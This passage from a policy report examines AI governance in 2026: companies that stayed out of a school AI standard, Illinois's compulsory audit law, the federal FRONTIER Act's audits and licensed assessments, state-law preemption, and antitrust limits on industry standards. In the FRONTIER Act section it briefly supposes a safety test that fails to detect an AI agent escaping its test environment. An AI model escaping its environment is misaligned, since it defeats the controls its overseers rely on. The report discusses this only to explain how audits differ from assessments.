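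A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a standard works. The White House accord is open to the same problem, because a company could sign it, hire a lenient auditor and still share the credit if its competitors did better.

### The holdouts compared

Google is the most important holdout from the school AI standard. Until August 2026, it let schools turn on Gemini only for students aged 18 or over, according to Education Week, so the union approached Google just as the company was opening Gemini to a much larger market. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that 37 House Democrats asked the Justice Department and the FTC on 30 November to investigate Google's reported threat to schools' use of Search. The lawmakers also sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter requesting information on student data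 and safeguards, which 25 incoming House members endorsed.

| Provider and standard | Form of non-participation | Stated reason | Market position | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, school AI standard | Silence | None | Dominant in US school technology | Accused of threatening schools' access to Search |
| OpenAI, school AI standard | Still negotiating | None for the delay | Maker of ChatGPT and a funder of the union's Academy | Had not signed by November 2026 |
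| Google, Student Privacy Pledge | Did not join at first | Had already made the same commitments | Major supplier to schools | Signed after about three months |
| Meta, EU Code | Refusal | Legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act | Large developer with its own social networks | Accepted a separate EU code on labelling AI content |
| xAI, EU Code | Signed one chapter of three | Copyright rules went too far | Challenger to larger developers | Signed the White House accord |
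| Gap, Bangladesh Accord | Refusal after talks | Unlimited legal liability | Large clothing retailer | Helped found the Alliance |
| Walmart, Bangladesh Accord | Refusal | Rules belonged to retailers, suppliers and government | Largest US retailer | Helped found the Alliance, then joined the tomato programme |
| Wendy's, tomato programme | Refusal | Had its own code and should not pay another company's workers | National restaurant chain | Bought tomatoes elsewhere |

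The documented reasons for staying out concern liability, control and duplication. Gap feared liability costs it could not predict, while Walmart and Wendy's wanted to keep control of decisions about suppliers. Their market positions suggest another explanation, that they could stay out because their customers had nowhere else to go. This is an inference, since none of them said so publicly, though a company would be unlikely to volunteer such a reason.

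The inference is most plausible for Google. Its tools are so central to many schools that few would leave over a privacy addendum, and the reported threat over Search suggests Google knows this. But Google may also object to particular terms, such as the limits on student profiling, or may not want to give a union the power to expel it. Its silence is consistent with any of these reasons.

A strong market position does not always keep a company out. Microsoft, one of the largest suppliers to schools, was the first to sign the AFT standard, though it can leave on 60 days' notice and was already funding the union's Academy. Walmart, which has far more buying power than most retailers, joined the tomato programme once it could see what joining would cost. This suggests that capping liability can win over some holdouts. The cap would have to be low enough for a company to budget for and high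 enough to make a breach expensive, which may be hard with a company as large as Google.

OpenAI and xAI are different kinds of holdout. OpenAI has said it wants an agreement, so districts could press it to set a date. xAI signed only part of the EU's code, which let companies sign chapters separately. The AFT could attract more companies by letting them sign its principles the same way, but a provider might then accept the accessibility duties and leave out the training ban.

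### Illinois makes outside audits compulsory

A statute binds companies that refuse to sign a voluntary commitment as well as those that sign. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted the same audit requirement in the California and New York laws, but neither final law included it.

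The policy must cover risks from models a company uses only internally, as well as those it releases. The act also sets rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). But the developer still hires the auditor, so the law may leave in place the incentive that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later. MultiState notes that this gives auditors time to develop the skills they need. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even the larger sum is small for a company with billions in revenue. An audit that found a serious failure might cost the company more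 by driving away customers and investors.

The act could affect practice throughout the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws have created "a de facto national compliance standard", because developers run the same models everywhere. A company could hardly write a separate safety policy for users in one state. The argument applies less well to school data, since a company can easily offer different contract terms in different states.

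SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used its model's certificate as a defence. This would have given companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but a lenient certifier could have left an injured person with a weaker case.

AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and given people a way to report misconduct by auditors. It would not by itself have made any developer hire an auditor. Neither bill became law in 2025.

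### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than Illinois by using two tests. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would set their duties according to their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
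| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance with its safety policy | The yearly audit, and an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

Suppose a company's policy requires only one test for dangerous cyber capabilities, and that test cannot detect an agent that escapes from its test environment. An auditor could truthfully report that the company ran the test, while an assessor could report that the company needs a better one. The audit that Illinois requires checks whether a company followed its policy, so it might not find fault with a weak policy that the company had followed.

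Only an organisation with a federal licence could carry out the assessment. To get the licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer failed to make.

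This rule gives an assessor a good reason to report bad news. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, a licensed assessor would risk losing its whole business if it were dishonest. But assessors might list every conceivable fault to protect themselves, which would make it harder for developers to tell which problems were urgent.

The rules for the yearly audit are simpler. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, although the developer may pay for the audit. A rule like this could make it hard for a developer to use an auditor it was trying to buy.

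Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the bill for letting licensed organisations compete and improve their methods. It also wanted the government to have more power to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Without that power, an assessor could identify a dangerous weakness and then have to wait for the company to act.

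Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December.

The November elections changed those plans. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

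If Congress did not pass the original bill before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, it would lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier safety rules from both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain, because the president's party will no longer control Congress.

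### One national rule or a minimum

The two versions of the FRONTIER Act also differ in how they would treat state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that the text would preserve general laws, protections for minors and states' rules for their own purchases, so a state could probably still require the AFT's terms when it buys software for schools. But Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

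Trahan's revision would treat the federal rules as a minimum. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state laws that protect people better would survive, but she had not released the full text by 29 November. The wording could matter a great deal, because each law may be stronger in a different way. If Illinois had higher penalties and the federal law had better auditors, a court would need a way to decide whether the Illinois law was more protective.

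The technology industry wants a single set of rules. Its trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but almost all of that comes from the extra taxes it expects if companies adopt AI faster, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The cost of following several different audit rules is a better argument, although the three existing state laws are fairly similar.

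### Do incumbents write rules they already meet?

Critics suspect that large companies support these standards because they will hurt smaller competitors. The newsletter AI Central made this argument about the White House accord. It pointed to a line saying that the accord's measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" later. It argued that the six signatories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so they would already comply if Congress turned the accord into law, while smaller developers would have to build all of this from nothing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, shares this suspicion.

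There is some evidence for this view. The Student Privacy Pledge largely described what its signatories said they were already doing. The accord also asked for less than several of its signatories had publicly demanded that month. OpenAI supports the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company that has already arranged outside assessments has less to fear from an audit requirement.

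The bill's supporters can reply that its duties fall on large companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says the bill concentrates on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced systems. The bill's text largely supports him. A start-up that had spent $300 million on AI would not need the yearly audit, however quickly its revenue grew, and neither would a developer that had spent $2 billion but earned only $20 million.

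This reply is weaker for companies just above the threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit costs $3 million a year. A developer that earned $60 million over three years would spend 15 per cent of its revenue on audits, while one that earned $60 billion would spend 0.015 per cent. The smaller company would have spent at least $1 billion on AI, so it could probably afford the audit, but the burden is still unequal. Legislators could reduce it by requiring less extensive audits of smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act partly does.

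One way to test the charge is to look at what a rule would make the largest companies change. Weingarten said the companies were slow to accept her terms because they would have to alter their products, so the AFT's training ban seems to have made some difference. The FRONTIER Act's assessment would stop OpenAI from relying on assessors that no public body had approved. The accord is the most open to the charge, because it set no deadlines and, if AI Central is right, committed signatories only to controls they all already had.

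Even a rule that mostly describes existing good practice can be worth having, because it stops a company from abandoning the practice when competition intensifies. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows how easily that can happen. The critics' concern is therefore a better reason to exempt small developers than to leave large ones unregulated.

### What rivals may agree on

Antitrust law limits how far companies can spread a standard by agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually accept common technical standards if their benefits outweigh any harm to competition. AI companies could probably agree on a shared test for whether chatbots encourage self-harm, provided each remained free to set its own prices and release dates.

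A safety motive does not make every agreement between competitors legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Developers that agreed with each other to delay their next models by six months would face a similar problem, even if the delay made those models safer.

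Companies can also misuse a standard to exclude a rival's product. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic tubing out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court held that they were not immune from antitrust liability. An AI standard would be open to the same objection if the largest companies designed its tests so that models with freely downloadable weights could not pass.

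These limits make peer punishment risky in practice, though it worked well in Han and colleagues' model. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to deny computing power or data to a developer that broke a safety promise, the developer could call the agreement a boycott. An independent body that applied published rules would be safer, particularly if it gave the accused company a hearing.

The AFT's method avoids part of the problem because each company signs separately with the Academy. The union can ask Google for Microsoft's terms on its own initiative, but promising Microsoft that it would do so might create legal trouble for both. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose the same terms on others. The AFT may not have that exemption here to begin with, because it does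 not represent the AI companies' employees.

Competitors have much more freedom when they ask the government to act, because courts generally protect joint lobbying even if the resulting law restricts competition. Developers that could not lawfully agree among themselves to delay their models could therefore ask Congress together to require the delay.
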